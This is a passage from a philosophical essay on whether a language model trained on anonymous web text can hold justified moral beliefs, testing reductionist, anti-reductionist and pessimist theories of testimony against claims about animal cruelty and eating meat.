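This works for the system only if it already has a justified belief about which facts matter. Otherwise, it would have to assume that people who are accurate about facts are also good moral judges, and nobody can measure how far that is true without a list of correct moral answers. Factual errors do give the system a reason to discount some writers, such as those who defend a practice by misdescribing it, and known bias can too. McGrath came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgment. Sherman notes that no independent check shows this directly, but financial interests distort people's judgment about other things, so they probably distort moral judgment too.

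The system can also assess writers' arguments. It doesn't need testimony to detect that a conclusion doesn't follow, and a writer who relies on fallacies deserves less trust. But arguing well doesn't make someone right. Peter Singer proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to reflect. McGrath objects that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet these standards, and that professors who far exceed them still contradict one another.

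Careful arguers can clarify what follows from a moral claim. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) defends a public role for philosophers and calls them "weak" moral experts because they draw out the valid implications of moral theories, whether or not their own moral beliefs are reliable. With their help, the system could be justified in believing that if an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's, most factory farming is wrong. To conclude that most factory farming is wrong, it would still need a reason to accept that animal suffering matters that much.

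### Scoring the system from outside

Perhaps researchers can supply the missing evidence by testing the finished system. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In all but one, researchers asked the models for verdicts, and in 52 (75%) they compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers or a panel of experts.

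These comparisons bring back the circle, because a high score shows that the system agrees with the people who supplied the answers, which is evidence of moral reliability only if those people are reliable. The system may also have learned from the same people, which would make the test more circular. Researchers often take their cases from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", on which language models train extensively. Of the 69 papers, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen widely available ones in training. A model could then get a high score by recalling forum users' judgments.

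Snoswell and colleagues raise the more basic objection that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral questions, and there is no neutral way to combine their opinions into a single correct answer. They would instead test whether a system is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Few papers in the survey tested for this. Only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, and 28 whether they were consistent. Although 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, none investigated whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

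These would be better tests of whether people can work with a system. Researchers can check its consistency and the honesty of its explanations without settling any moral dispute, but somebody has to use moral judgment to decide which verdicts are acceptable. The proposal is also meant to help people who disagree cooperate, so a system that calls eating meat wrong and one that calls it permissible would both pass if they argued well. Passing therefore gives a reductionist no reason to believe either system. The researchers set aside extreme cases in which one answer is clearly unreasonable, and torturing an animal for amusement is probably one of them.

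Researchers could test a system's moral advice by its results rather than by people's opinions. McGrath mentions the idea that unrest in a society is evidence of injustice, and researchers could similarly check whether people who follow the system's advice have fewer lasting quarrels. This might reveal bad advice about friendship or fairness at work. It would be less useful for advice about eating meat, because animals cannot report how the advice turned out, and people disagree about how much animal suffering should count.

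### Treating the system as an instrument

The reductionist's requirements apply to hearers of testimony, so they might seem not to apply if we treat the system as an instrument, like a thermometer for moral opinion. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, explains why standard theories do not count machines as testifiers. These theories assume that a testifier intends to inform someone, can be held responsible as a rational agent, and can be trusted in the sense that allows for betrayal. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that seem to the hearer like a person's words.

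These categories concern people who learn from a machine, but neither would remove the need for evidence of reliability. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out Ernest Sosa's view that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so. For example, the user might have seen it give good results or heard from others that it works. A reductionist would then ask how those others knew. If the system is an instrument for detecting moral truth, we still need a way to check its reliability.

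The history of thermometers gives some hope that moral judges could gradually come to correct one another without already knowing the right answers. Iizuka reports a point by Freiman and Miller that no single thermometer provides the standard of temperature. Instead, people define better standards by comparing several of the best thermometers available. But this works because good thermometers give nearly the same reading, whereas careful moral judges reach opposite conclusions about eating meat.

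Iizuka also shows how a hearer can get true beliefs from an unreliable source by filtering what it produces. Let *a* be the probability that a claim from the source is true, and *b* the probability that the hearer judges a claim correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an accepted claim is true is:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a source is right 60% of the time and a hearer judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the hearer accepts are true. If the hearer can only guess, the figure stays at 60%. If the source is right only half the time, a hearer who judges correctly 90% of the time accepts claims that are 90% true, entirely because of the hearer's own judgment. A language model in training has no way to judge moral claims except by what it has learned from the source, and a user who asks it about the ethics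 of eating meat can judge its answer only if they already have some ability to judge the question.

A more modest reading of the instrument would be easier to calibrate. Iizuka observes that someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 usually concludes only that it is about five to two. Similarly, a user could take "eating meat is permissible" to mean that most people who write about the subject lean that way. Researchers can check this claim against surveys, as Zewail and colleagues did with models' estimates of moral opinion in 48 nations. The user would then have a justified belief about what people think, but would still have to decide whether those people are right.

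### What a reductionist should say about cruelty and meat

Writers who use different methods agree that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong, and few of them gain anything by saying so, which gives the claim more support than any single writer could. The system can observe much of this in the text. It can also use independent factual reports to establish that animals feel pain and try to escape it, but not that pain counts against an act. A reductionist would therefore deny that the system's belief is justified, because the inference from agreement to truth depends on a moral assumption that the system learned from the same writers.

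Lackey's hybrid view, however, can count the belief about cruelty as justified, because it keeps only a weaker form of the reductionist's requirement. The system's reasons must make it not irrational to rely on the writers, but they do not have to support the whole inference. Widespread agreement among people familiar with pain is enough to meet this requirement. The writers must also be reliable about cruelty.

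Neither view would justify an unqualified belief that eating meat is wrong or that it is permissible. The system knows too little about the individual writers, their disagreement limits how reliable they can be as a group, and careful people on both sides pass every test that does not assume an answer. A reductionist could still let the system believe that people are divided, that some arguments on each side are fallacious, and that particular conclusions about farming follow from particular views about animal suffering.

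## Whether an anti-reductionist can accept moral beliefs drawn from a corpus

A reductionist rejects the system's belief about cruelty because the system has no reason of its own to think that moral agreement leads to truth. Anti-reductionists don't require such a reason. They hold that Ruth may believe the stranger at the bus stop unless she has grounds for doubt, and a system could believe an unsigned post on the same terms. But they have to explain where this right to believe comes from, and most of their explanations were meant for people talking to each other.

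### Reid's instincts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Reid thought that nature gives people matching dispositions to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, along with some sense of when not to trust a speaker. On this view, Ruth's trust in the stranger is much like her trust in her eyes. In a chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, Reid describes the belief that comes with perception as "the effect of instinct" and denies that it involves any reasoning.

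Anonymity weakens this ground for trust only to a limited extent. Goldberg worried that nobody can penalise unidentified writers for carelessness, but an inborn inclination to tell the truth does not depend on penalties. Herbert (2025) similarly argues in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* that people who have internalised the social norm of truth telling follow it even when nobody could catch them lying.

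However, people who are inclined to tell the truth are only inclined to say what they believe. Owen's sincere report about his puppy is almost certainly true because he can see the puppy, but a sincere verdict on eating meat is true only if the writer judges such questions well. Reid also believed that people have a natural moral sense, which might make their verdicts reliable, but it evidently does not lead everyone to the same conclusion about meat.

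The hearer's side of Reid's account fits a language model even less well. Training does produce something like a child's credulity, since the models Slocum and colleagues trained absorbed most of the plausible falsehoods in their documents. But Reid thinks children's trust works because it developed among people who mostly tell the truth, whereas developers chose the models' training method because it predicts text well, whether or not the text is true.

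### Burge's argument from intelligibility

Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people may accept whatever others intelligibly present as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) reconstructs the argument in two steps. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only a being with beliefs and intentions can produce such a statement. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings form beliefs in ways that are reliable in normal conditions.

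One objection to Burge is that rational people sometimes lie. He replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may act in his own interest but goes against this function, so a hearer may presume that a speaker is sincere unless something suggests otherwise.

The argument does not depend on who the speaker is, and Graham notes that it would apply equally to a Martian. It therefore applies to unsigned text more easily than Reid's account does. It does not cover a villain's speech or a joke, because nobody presents those as true. Machine-written pages are also a problem. They are intelligible, but *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that nobody is there to answer questions about such sentences or stake a reputation on them. A system that has learned how common these pages are has a reason not to infer a rational author from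 every intelligible paragraph.

Graham accepts Burge's principle for the sake of argument but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason, partly because something can have a function without performing it reliably. Rabbits have a mechanism for detecting danger, but it may set them running mostly when there is none, because a false alarm harms a rabbit much less than failing to notice a fox. Moral judgment could work the same way. A community that condemned every unfamiliar practice would catch the few harmful ones, but most of its verdicts would be false.

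Burge can allow for some unreliable speakers because, on his account, a hearer who unknowingly enters abnormal conditions keeps her right to believe what she is told. On Graham's reading, the normal conditions for understanding speech include those in which the hearer learned her language. If Ruth learned English among honest people and then moves to a town full of liars, she may believe them until she has reason not to. A language model learned its language from the corpus itself, so if most of the moral claims there are false, it had no earlier, more reliable conditions that could count as normal.

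### Coady's argument from interpretation

Coady defends default trust by trying to show that testimony, in the words of Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, "must be reliable if a public language is possible at all". According to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, he draws on the philosophers Donald Davidson and Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people can communicate only if many of their beliefs are true.

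Suppose Ruth moves to a village whose language she does not know. If the villagers say "gola" mostly when a dog is present, she can translate it as "dog". If they say it just as often about cats, clouds and empty rooms, she no longer has a reason to think that "gola" means "dog", so she cannot conclude that they are making false reports about dogs. On Coady's view, nobody could discover a community whose reports were mostly false, because nobody could identify what its members were reporting.

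To test the argument on a moral word, suppose Ruth suspects that "vesh" means "wrong". The villagers call murder, theft and betrayal vesh, which fits. If they instead applied the word to kindness and never to murder, she would look for another translation. But she could keep her translation after learning that half the village calls eating meat vesh and the other half does not. English-speaking vegans and farmers likewise understand each other when they argue about whether eating meat is wrong. Coady's argument therefore supports neither side of the dispute about meat.

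We can interpret people's moral words only if they are right about most basic moral matters, but they can be wrong about any particular one. For example, we can translate the French word for "wrong" as Parisians used it when they were burning cats, and ancient Greek moral words even though most free Greeks accepted slavery. This requirement therefore gives some support to the claim that torturing animals is wrong, but only as one of many basic claims, most of which must be true.

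Even this may be too generous, because Ruth could identify "vesh" by how people use it, for example to scold children, justify punishments and express guilt. She could then translate it as "wrong" even if the villagers' list of wrong acts looked very strange to her. And if she does rely on their list, she checks it against her own moral beliefs, which ensures only that the villagers largely agree with her, not that they are right.

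The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other defenders of default trust, including Graham and Alvin Plantinga, reject Coady's argument. It also describes how Tomoji Shogenji used the argument to defend reductionism. If a child can learn what "dog" means only by observing that people's words fit the world, then by the time she understands what people say, she already has evidence that they are reliable. A system trained only on text learns how "dog" relates to other words but never observes a dog, so Shogenji's reply applies to Ruth but not to the system.

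### The blogger and the alien diary

Elizabeth Fricker's standard case against default trust is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. A reader who knows nothing about the blogger has no reason to doubt the post, so anti-reductionism seems to allow her to believe it. Fricker thinks believing it would be gullible. If Fricker is right, the problem is serious for a corpus, which contains an enormous number of such posts.

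In Lackey's case, Sam sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It appears to be a diary in English, and it reports that tigers ate some of the author's companions while they were exploring Earth. Sam has no evidence that the report is false, but Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe it. As Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* recounts, Lackey points out that deception might be normal among these aliens, that they might use "not" to affirm things, or that their diaries might be science fiction.

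Versions of these possibilities are ordinary features of a corpus, which contains trolls, ironists and villains' speeches copied out of novels.

Some anti-reductionists reply that Sam may believe the diary, and that being too suspicious is also a vice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel case from Green. Someone suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place and sees objects through what looks like a window, but it might be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without ruling out a screen, it is unclear why Sam must rule out Lackey's possibilities before believing the diary.

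Perrine agrees with Lackey that Sam doesn't know what happened to the aliens, but thinks this is because Sam has a defeater. Like most adults, Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong, and he knows he has never dealt with an alien before. Together, these facts should make him doubt the diary. If he thought a human being had written it, he could dismiss the odder possibilities, because he knows how rare they are in human writing. Perrine thinks that if Sam were four years old and knew nothing about how testimony misleads people, he could learn about the tigers from the diary. Experience therefore raises the standard a hearer has to meet.

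Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, objects that replies which rely on a hearer's background information turn out to be forms of reductionism. Perrine answers that experience creates some doubts and helps to remove others, but does not create the right to believe. His view therefore differs from reductionism in theory, although following either may often lead an experienced adult to the same beliefs.

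On Perrine's account, a system early in training resembles the four-year-old. By the end it has processed accounts of hoaxes, propaganda, satire and trolling, so it should meet an adult's standard. A moral belief that was justified when the system acquired it could lose its justification as the system learned where such text comes from. But the same experience can remove doubts. The system has learned to suspect a joke or an attempt to shock when a writer praises the torture of cats, but has much less reason to suspect either when a writer condemns such torture.

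Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker without evidence that the speaker is reliable, but not when there is evidence that the speaker is unreliable. A further objection to this middle position extends Laurence BonJour's argument about a person with a reliable power of clairvoyance to testimony. If evidence of unreliability takes away the right to believe, then a lack of evidence of reliability should take it away too. Green replies that fraud law makes the same distinction, since a victim who ignored clear warning signs cannot claim to have relied on the fraudster justifiably, but a victim who merely lacked evidence of his honesty can. The analogy shows that the middle position is coherent, but not that it is right about belief, because courts also have a reason to discourage fraud.

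### When default rights conflict

If Ruth reads an unsigned post that says eating meat is wrong, she is entitled to believe it by default. If she then reads another that says eating meat is permissible, each post gives her a reason to think the other is false. If the first post still justified her belief, her moral views would depend on the order in which she read the posts, and a model's would depend on the order of its training data. The only non-arbitrary result is that neither post justifies her in believing what it says.

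A denial does not always cancel a default right, because the denial may itself be open to doubt. If every denial did, the system could hardly believe anything, since somebody online has defended even cruelty to animals. Malagutti distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which count against the claim itself, from undercutting ones, such as evidence that the speaker is a habitual joker. A post in praise of torturing cats is a rebutting defeater for the claim that torturing cats is wrong. Signs that the writer only wants to shock people undercut the post, so the system can still believe the claim. Neither side of the argument about meat can dismiss the other in this way.

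When writers disagree, the number on each side might break the tie. An anti-reductionist's default right to believe strangers amounts to a presumption that they are right more often than not, which a reductionist would need evidence for. Suppose that the writers on each question amount to ten independent voices, each with a 60% chance of being right, and that the system starts from even odds. If all ten condemn torture for amusement, the probability that it is wrong is about 98%. If seven call eating meat permissible and three call it wrong, the probability that it is permissible is about 84%, which looks like a good reason to lean towards "permissible" without being certain.

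The lean depends on giving both sides the same presumption. If the seven voices belong to people who eat meat, their interest in the answer counts against them. If this made them no more reliable than chance and left the other three at 60%, the probability that eating meat is wrong would be about 77%. A defender of meat could reply that vegans also have an interest in the answer, such as keeping their friends' approval. Counting voices therefore cannot settle the question until the system has decided which side keeps the presumption, and it cannot decide that by default.

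Even when sources conflict, the system may accept some beliefs because both sides share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives who investigate a theft from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief, and it seems you may believe them. The case is meant as an objection to the view that a hearer inherits the speaker's evidence, because the detectives' combined evidence does not support a single thief. Moral traditions are in a similar position when they condemn cruelty for incompatible reasons. Likewise, vegans and farmers who disagree about slaughter might both say that beating a pig out of spite is wrong, and the system may accept this from them.

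Troublingly, a developer can restore the default right by deleting opposing testimony. If a developer filtered out every website that criticised eating meat, the system would encounter no testimony against "eating meat is permissible" and could believe it by default. An anti-reductionist can consistently say that the belief is justified but badly informed, and that the developer is at fault. But this means accepting that a system can gain justification for a moral belief because testimony was removed from its corpus.

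### Sensitivity to defeaters

Having no reason to doubt a report does little to justify a hearer's belief in it if she would have ignored such a reason anyway. Herbert recounts Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who never considers that anyone might be lying or mistaken. She believes a true report that she has no reason to doubt, but would have believed it just as readily if she had had excellent reasons to doubt it. Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified.

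Fricker thought that only reductionists could require hearers to watch for signs of untrustworthiness. Goldberg and Henderson replied that anti-reductionists can require this too, without requiring hearers to have positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be largely about which views should be called "anti-reductionism".

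A hearer can meet this condition without deliberately checking what they are told. Goldberg suggests that people continually and unconsciously compare what they hear with what they already believe, and stop to think only when the two conflict. If Owen told Ruth that his puppy was forty years old, she would notice the error even without a policy of checking his claims.

Training makes a system very sensitive to one kind of defeater, contrary testimony. If many more writers had sincerely defended cruelty, the system would have learned to give their view more weight, because its predictions follow what people write. It is much less sensitive to evidence that undercuts a source. Slocum and colleagues' warning labels did little to weaken belief in plausible claims but worked better on absurd ones, which suggests a process something like Goldberg's comparison with existing beliefs. Krasheninnikov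 and colleagues found that a model could learn to discount a tagged source, but only after other text had repeatedly contradicted that source.

A system trained in this way therefore shares part of Polyanna's fault. It would probably have come to believe that torturing animals for amusement is wrong even if a note on every page had said that the author did not mean it. If Goldberg and Henderson require sensitivity to undercutting defeaters as well as rebutting ones, and if these results carry over to moral claims, then the belief's justification is doubtful as far as it rests on training.

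People may not do much better. Herbert reviews experiments in which observers watch short videos and judge whether each speaker is lying. Their accuracy is usually within a few percentage points of the 50% they would get by guessing. These experiments test whether people can read tone and fidgeting, not whether they notice that a claim conflicts with what they know. Still, a condition strict enough to exclude the system on this evidence might exclude many human hearers too.

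### Giving one's word

Defenders of assurance views think that both main theories leave out the relationship between speaker and hearer. When Owen tells Ruth that he has a puppy, he gives her evidence, as muddy paw prints on his carpet would, but he also invites her to trust him and gives her his word. On these views, that assurance is at least part of what justifies her belief.

Ordinary writers in a corpus were not addressing the system, so they did not give it their word. On an assurance view, the system therefore lacks the justification that comes from being given someone's word, whether for believing that eating meat is wrong or for believing that torturing animals is wrong. People who write a document for a model to learn from come closer to giving it their word, but they do so in post-training.

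Lackey uses an eavesdropper to argue against the view. Suppose Owen tells Ruth that a shop is open and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows as much about Owen as Ruth does and is just as good at judging what people say. Ruth's belief does not seem better justified than Evelyn's. Ruth may be entitled to complain if Owen was careless, but this gives her no better grounds for thinking the shop is open.

Another objection is that assurance demands too much of hearers. In Edward Hinchman's version, the hearer must recognise that the speaker intends her to gain a reason for belief, and to gain it by recognising this intention. Most children cannot think about other people's thoughts in this way until they are about five or six, but they learn from their parents long before then. Assurance may explain why Ruth would feel betrayed if Owen lied to her, but it does not explain all learning from testimony.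 The lack of assurance therefore does not rule out the system's beliefs.

### Reliability outside the hearer

On Lackey's own view, as Malagutti explains it, the speaker's reliability makes the belief likely to be true, and the hearer's reasons make it rational to accept. Lackey designed the view for one speaker and one hearer, so it is awkward to apply to training, where the system's belief about cruelty comes from a great many writers, some of them careless. The natural way to extend it is to ask whether the writers who shaped the belief were reliable as a group.

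Requiring speakers to be reliable has an odd result when the hearer cannot tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones. David Barnett imagines that Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that the traffic on one motorway is bad, and that Umar, who is not, tells you that another is clear. You have no reason to trust one more than the other. If justification depends on the speaker's reliability, you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which seems wrong. Lackey's requirement that the hearer have reasons does not remove the asymmetry, because your reasons are equally good in both cases.

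The same thing could happen with the ethics of eating meat. Suppose vegans are in fact the better judges. A system trained mostly on vegan websites would then meet the speaker requirement, and one trained mostly on farming forums would not, although both would have the same kind of grounds for their views. But both would also have learned that many thoughtful people disagree. Neither could rationally rely on its own side's testimony alone, so on Lackey's view neither would be justified in an unqualified verdict.

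Other philosophers look beyond the individual speaker. Goldberg describes two cases in which Wilma believes her reliable friend Fred. Fred knows what he is talking about in the first case, but in the second he makes up a story that happens to be true. Wilma's thinking is the same in both, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first. According to Adler's review of Goldberg's book *Anti-Individualism*, its main thesis is that knowledge from testimony depends partly on things outside the hearer's mind. Jesper Kallestrup and Duncan Pritchard, among others, extend this to the people around the hearer, who they say must also be reliable for her to gain knowledge from any one of them.

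On a more permissive view, the community's reliability justifies the hearer's belief even if she is not vigilant at all. Herbert illustrates the appeal of this view with a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Someone who picks blindfolded will usually get a red marble, without needing to inspect each one. Similarly, if most people in a community tell the truth, a hearer who believes everyone will usually be right. Herbert concludes that anyone who still requires hearers to monitor speakers must appeal to something other than reliability.

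This approach suits a corpus better than the others because it does not require an identifiable speaker. It also treats the two moral claims differently. If torturing animals for amusement is wrong, almost every sincere statement on the subject is true, and a system that accepts them blindly will rarely form a false belief. Writers are so divided on eating meat that blind acceptance would often produce false beliefs, whichever side is right.

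Much depends on which writers make up the community. The members of a vegan society's forum nearly all agree about meat, so testimony on the subject would appear almost unanimous if a system counted only them. But there is no good reason to draw the boundary there for a model trained on the web as a whole. Whether the wider community is reliable about cruelty also depends on the moral truth, which counting opinions cannot establish. An anti-reductionist can accept this, because the system needs a reliable community but does not need to prove that it has one. A reductionist will reply that people in a slave-owning society could have said the same about their own community. They could have, but on the anti-reductionist view they would have been mistaken about its reliability, and their belief in slavery would have been unjustified.

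### The verdict on cruelty, meat and obscure claims

An anti-reductionist can accept the system's belief that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong. The writers' anonymity is a reason for doubt, but many people condemn cruelty under their own names, as the anonymous writers do. Most of the posts that defend cruelty are too obviously provocative to count for much. Anyone who requires the system to be sensitive to every kind of defeater should be more hesitant, because warnings have little effect in training. The system learned from the same writers that pain counts against an act, so a reductionist denies that the belief is justified. An anti-reductionist lets the system accept that premise by default too.

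Both theories imply that the system is not justified in believing either side about eating meat, but for different reasons. On the reductionist view, it never had adequate grounds for believing either side, whereas on the anti-reductionist view, each side's testimony would have been enough by itself, but the conflict between them removes the justification. The system may still believe what both sides accept, and it may lean one way if it finds reason to trust some writers more than others.

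The theories differ most over moral claims that hardly anyone discusses. Suppose that a few unsigned posts say it is wrong to keep a guinea pig without a companion, and that nobody in the corpus disagrees. A reductionist would tell the system to look for independent evidence that guinea pigs suffer when alone, and for a reason to think that this suffering matters. An anti-reductionist would let it believe the posts unless something about them seemed suspicious. The case resembles that of Fricker's anonymous blogger. Anti-reductionists find the charge of gullibility hardest to answer here, since a claim may have gone unchallenged only because few people read it.

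## What a pessimist about moral testimony should conclude

If an anti-reductionist lets the system believe unsigned posts about whether it is wrong to keep a guinea pig alone, they are treating those posts like unsigned posts about what guinea pigs eat. Pessimists think moral posts need different treatment, because they object to taking even a trusted friend's word on a moral question. If Ruth should not believe that eating meat is wrong just because her friend Owen says so, it would be surprising if a system could properly believe it because many strangers say so. Whether relying on strangers is worse than relying on Owen depends on why the pessimist objects to relying on Owen.

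### Whether moral testimony can supply knowledge

On the unavailability view, nobody can gain moral knowledge from testimony. Robert Hopkins examined five arguments for this view in 2007, rejected them all, and concluded that pessimists should adopt the unusability view instead. Hills also finds the usual arguments weak. One is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. But then people should stop making moral judgments, and pessimists want them to make their own. Another is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which nobody learns by being told. Being kind without being patronising may be a skill, but Ruth could learn from Owen that she should be kind. A third is that nobody can understand a moral claim, and so know it, without knowing why it is true. Hills replies that we can understand "that remark was unkind" without knowing what made it unkind.

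These arguments apply equally to a friend and to a corpus, but doubts about expertise become stronger when nobody can identify the speaker, because the usual replies to them stop working. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that Ruth could test an adviser on moral questions she judges well and then defer on others. She could also learn from other people that the adviser is reliable, as most of us do with scientists. Hills adds that Ruth only needs someone with the experience and judgment to be right about this question, not someone who is right about everything. These replies work only if Ruth knows whose opinion she is getting. A system that learns from an unsigned comment about veal cannot compare it with the writer's other opinions or find out whether other people consider the writer reliable.

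Howell doubts that worries about expertise can fully explain what is odd about moral deference. Suppose Ruth forgets her moral views after an accident and then discovers that she used to believe abortion was wrong. It would be strange for her to readopt the belief on that basis, although she has no particular reason to distrust her former self. If she had forgotten a friend's name, she would accept what she used to believe. Howell seems right that pessimists are worried about something other than expertise, but this does not remove the doubts about a corpus's reliability, because a system could have an unreliable source and also be wrong to defer to a reliable one.

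Another unavailability argument concerns warrant, which is what makes a true belief knowledge. Perhaps a speaker can pass on warrant only if he has it. Aggregation would then be a serious problem, because training may produce a belief that no writer held. Jones answers with another of Lackey's cases. Hans has been wrongly told that his brain surgery will make him hallucinate trees. After leaving hospital, he sees a real tree in the park and mentions it to Bruno, who knows nothing about the surgery. Hans no longer has good grounds for trusting his eyes, but Bruno still seems to learn that there is a tree. Jones concludes that testimony can give a hearer justification that the speaker lacks.

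This conclusion leads to a difficulty that Jones calls "justification laundering". If Ruth makes a claim without justification and later hears it from someone else, she seems to become justified in believing it. Jones replies that rival theories have similar problems. If justification consists in having beliefs that fit together, for example, a person with inconsistent beliefs could become justified by dropping one at random. The difficulty is therefore not unique to testimony, but that does not make laundering harmless. Ruth might at least recognise the claim as her own, whereas when a language model writes a web page about eating meat and the page enters its successor's corpus, there may be nothing to show where the opinion came from.

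McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, gives a more general reply to the unavailability view. McShane defends the "No Difference Thesis", that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they transmit warrant. McShane's main argument is that all the major theories of testimony, reductionist and non-reductionist, support the thesis. McShane then rejects five attempts to undermine it.

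Even if McShane's thesis is true, the system may be unable to gain moral knowledge from its corpus. Suppose the corpus contains thousands of unsigned posts about whether a herb cures headaches. The writers are split 70 to 30, most have already spent money on the herb, and nobody has tested it. These posts would not give the system knowledge about the herb, and McShane's thesis allows moral posts to be equally unhelpful for the same reasons. Moral claims are also harder to check than claims about the herb, because nobody knows how to run a trial that would show whether eating meat is wrong. So an unavailability pessimist can give up the claim that moral testimony never supplies knowledge and still deny that the anonymous, conflicting moral testimony in a training corpus does.

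The same argument is much weaker when applied to the claim that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong, because so few writers dispute that claim. But Howell observes that deference on undisputed moral matters seems "if anything worse" than deference on controversial ones. The evidence from testimony is better for the agreed claim than for the contested one, but pessimists who object to something other than the evidence may think deference on the agreed claim is worse.

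### Verdicts without understanding

On the unusability view, Ruth can learn from Owen that eating meat is wrong but should not rely on it. The norm that Hopkins suggests requires her to grasp the moral reasons for herself, and Hills describes in detail what grasping them involves. Suppose the claim is that torturing a cat for amusement is wrong, and the reason is that it causes great pain for a trivial pleasure. In suitable circumstances, someone who understands why the claim is true can:

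- follow another person's explanation of why it is true;
- explain it in their own words;
- infer from the reason that torturing the cat is wrong;
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, for example about setting off fireworks in a kennel to watch the dogs panic;
- give the right reason when told that torturing the cat is wrong;
- give the right reason when told that a similar act is wrong.

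A verdict without reasons does not provide these abilities, however many people give it. Agreement among independent writers can make a claim much more probable, but it does not help the hearer explain why the claim is true. A hearer who relies on a wise friend's verdict therefore breaks the norm just as much as one who relies on the combined verdicts of anonymous strangers. Conflicting testimony may even help, because people who disagree about eating meat give their reasons, whereas few people explain why torturing a cat is wrong.

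Hills thinks understanding matters partly because of moral worth, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives the correct change only because somebody told him to, he does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. Howell replies by imagining that Bobby and Sally both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason, even though she learned it from someone else. Hills could answer that Sally still does not see what makes lying wrong. A pessimist who accepts Howell's reply should care less about where the system got its belief and more about its reason for acting, for example whether it spares an animal because cruelty is wrong or because people disapprove of cruelty.

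Fileva objects that we often accept moral judgments made without understanding. In the trolley problem, people decide whether to save five lives by causing one death. They give different answers to different versions and find it very hard to explain why. Few philosophers think relying on such intuitions is improper, so a lack of understanding cannot explain what is wrong with relying on testimony.

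Howell's character Urkel has the opposite problem. He has mastered moral theory and can work out what follows from any set of principles, but he has no moral intuitions. He therefore asks an imaginary app, Google Morals, whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and reasons from its answer. Howell calls this foundational deference, because Urkel takes a basic value from someone else. He finds it more troubling than derivative deference, such as when a person asks a priest how to apply values the two already share. Empirical deference, which concerns only the facts, seems unproblematic.

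A language model trained on text is in much the same position as Urkel. It can explain at length why factory farming is wrong if animal pain matters, but it learned that animal pain matters from the people who wrote its training text. In the case of the guinea pig posts, if the system already has an acceptable belief that suffering counts against an act, it can learn from strangers that guinea pigs suffer when kept alone and draw the moral conclusion itself. A pessimist should then object only to its deference on a few basic values, such as the one about suffering.

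Most pessimists allow that children may defer on these basic values. Howell says that children must defer to become moral agents, so their deference is not even slightly bad. He adds that moral knowledge taken from elders may be feeble at first and improve as children learn the reasons. If the exception exists because a beginner has no other way to start, it applies to a system in training too. A pessimist could then accept that the system first believed cruelty was wrong because writers said so, but would object if that remained its only reason.

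### Virtue, feeling and autonomy

Howell himself explains what is wrong with deference in terms of character. Suppose Google Morals is known to be reliable, and Gary, who distrusts his own moral intuitions, consults it about every moral question and does what it says. Gary has the virtue of wanting to get things right, but his actions do not express kindness or honesty. A generous person reliably gives, feels good about giving and believes that giving is right, and these dispositions belong together. Gary's belief that he should give may remain isolated from his feelings and his other beliefs.

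Training may connect beliefs better than looking up answers does. Gary receives one sentence from an app, whereas a model learns about cruelty from novels, laws and apologies that also shape its other responses. If the model objects to cruelty in an essay and forbids it in the rules for a petting zoo, its belief is not isolated in the way Gary's is, although the model may have no accompanying feelings. Beliefs about meat are harder to connect, because writers disagree and their majority views on related questions may be inconsistent. A single sage with consistent views would be a better teacher in this respect. Hills doubts that isolation is a special fault of testimony, since someone might "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to their other beliefs. She also points out that a belief taken from testimony can become integrated later.

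Other accounts appeal to feeling. David Enoch, who defends moral deference, suggests that it makes us uneasy because we expect people to respond emotionally to what makes an act wrong, such as the animal's pain. Fileva replies that a person can properly judge that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without being distressed by it. If moral judgment does require feeling, a language model without feelings would fail no matter who wrote its corpus, so this account gives a pessimist no reason to object to anonymous text in particular.

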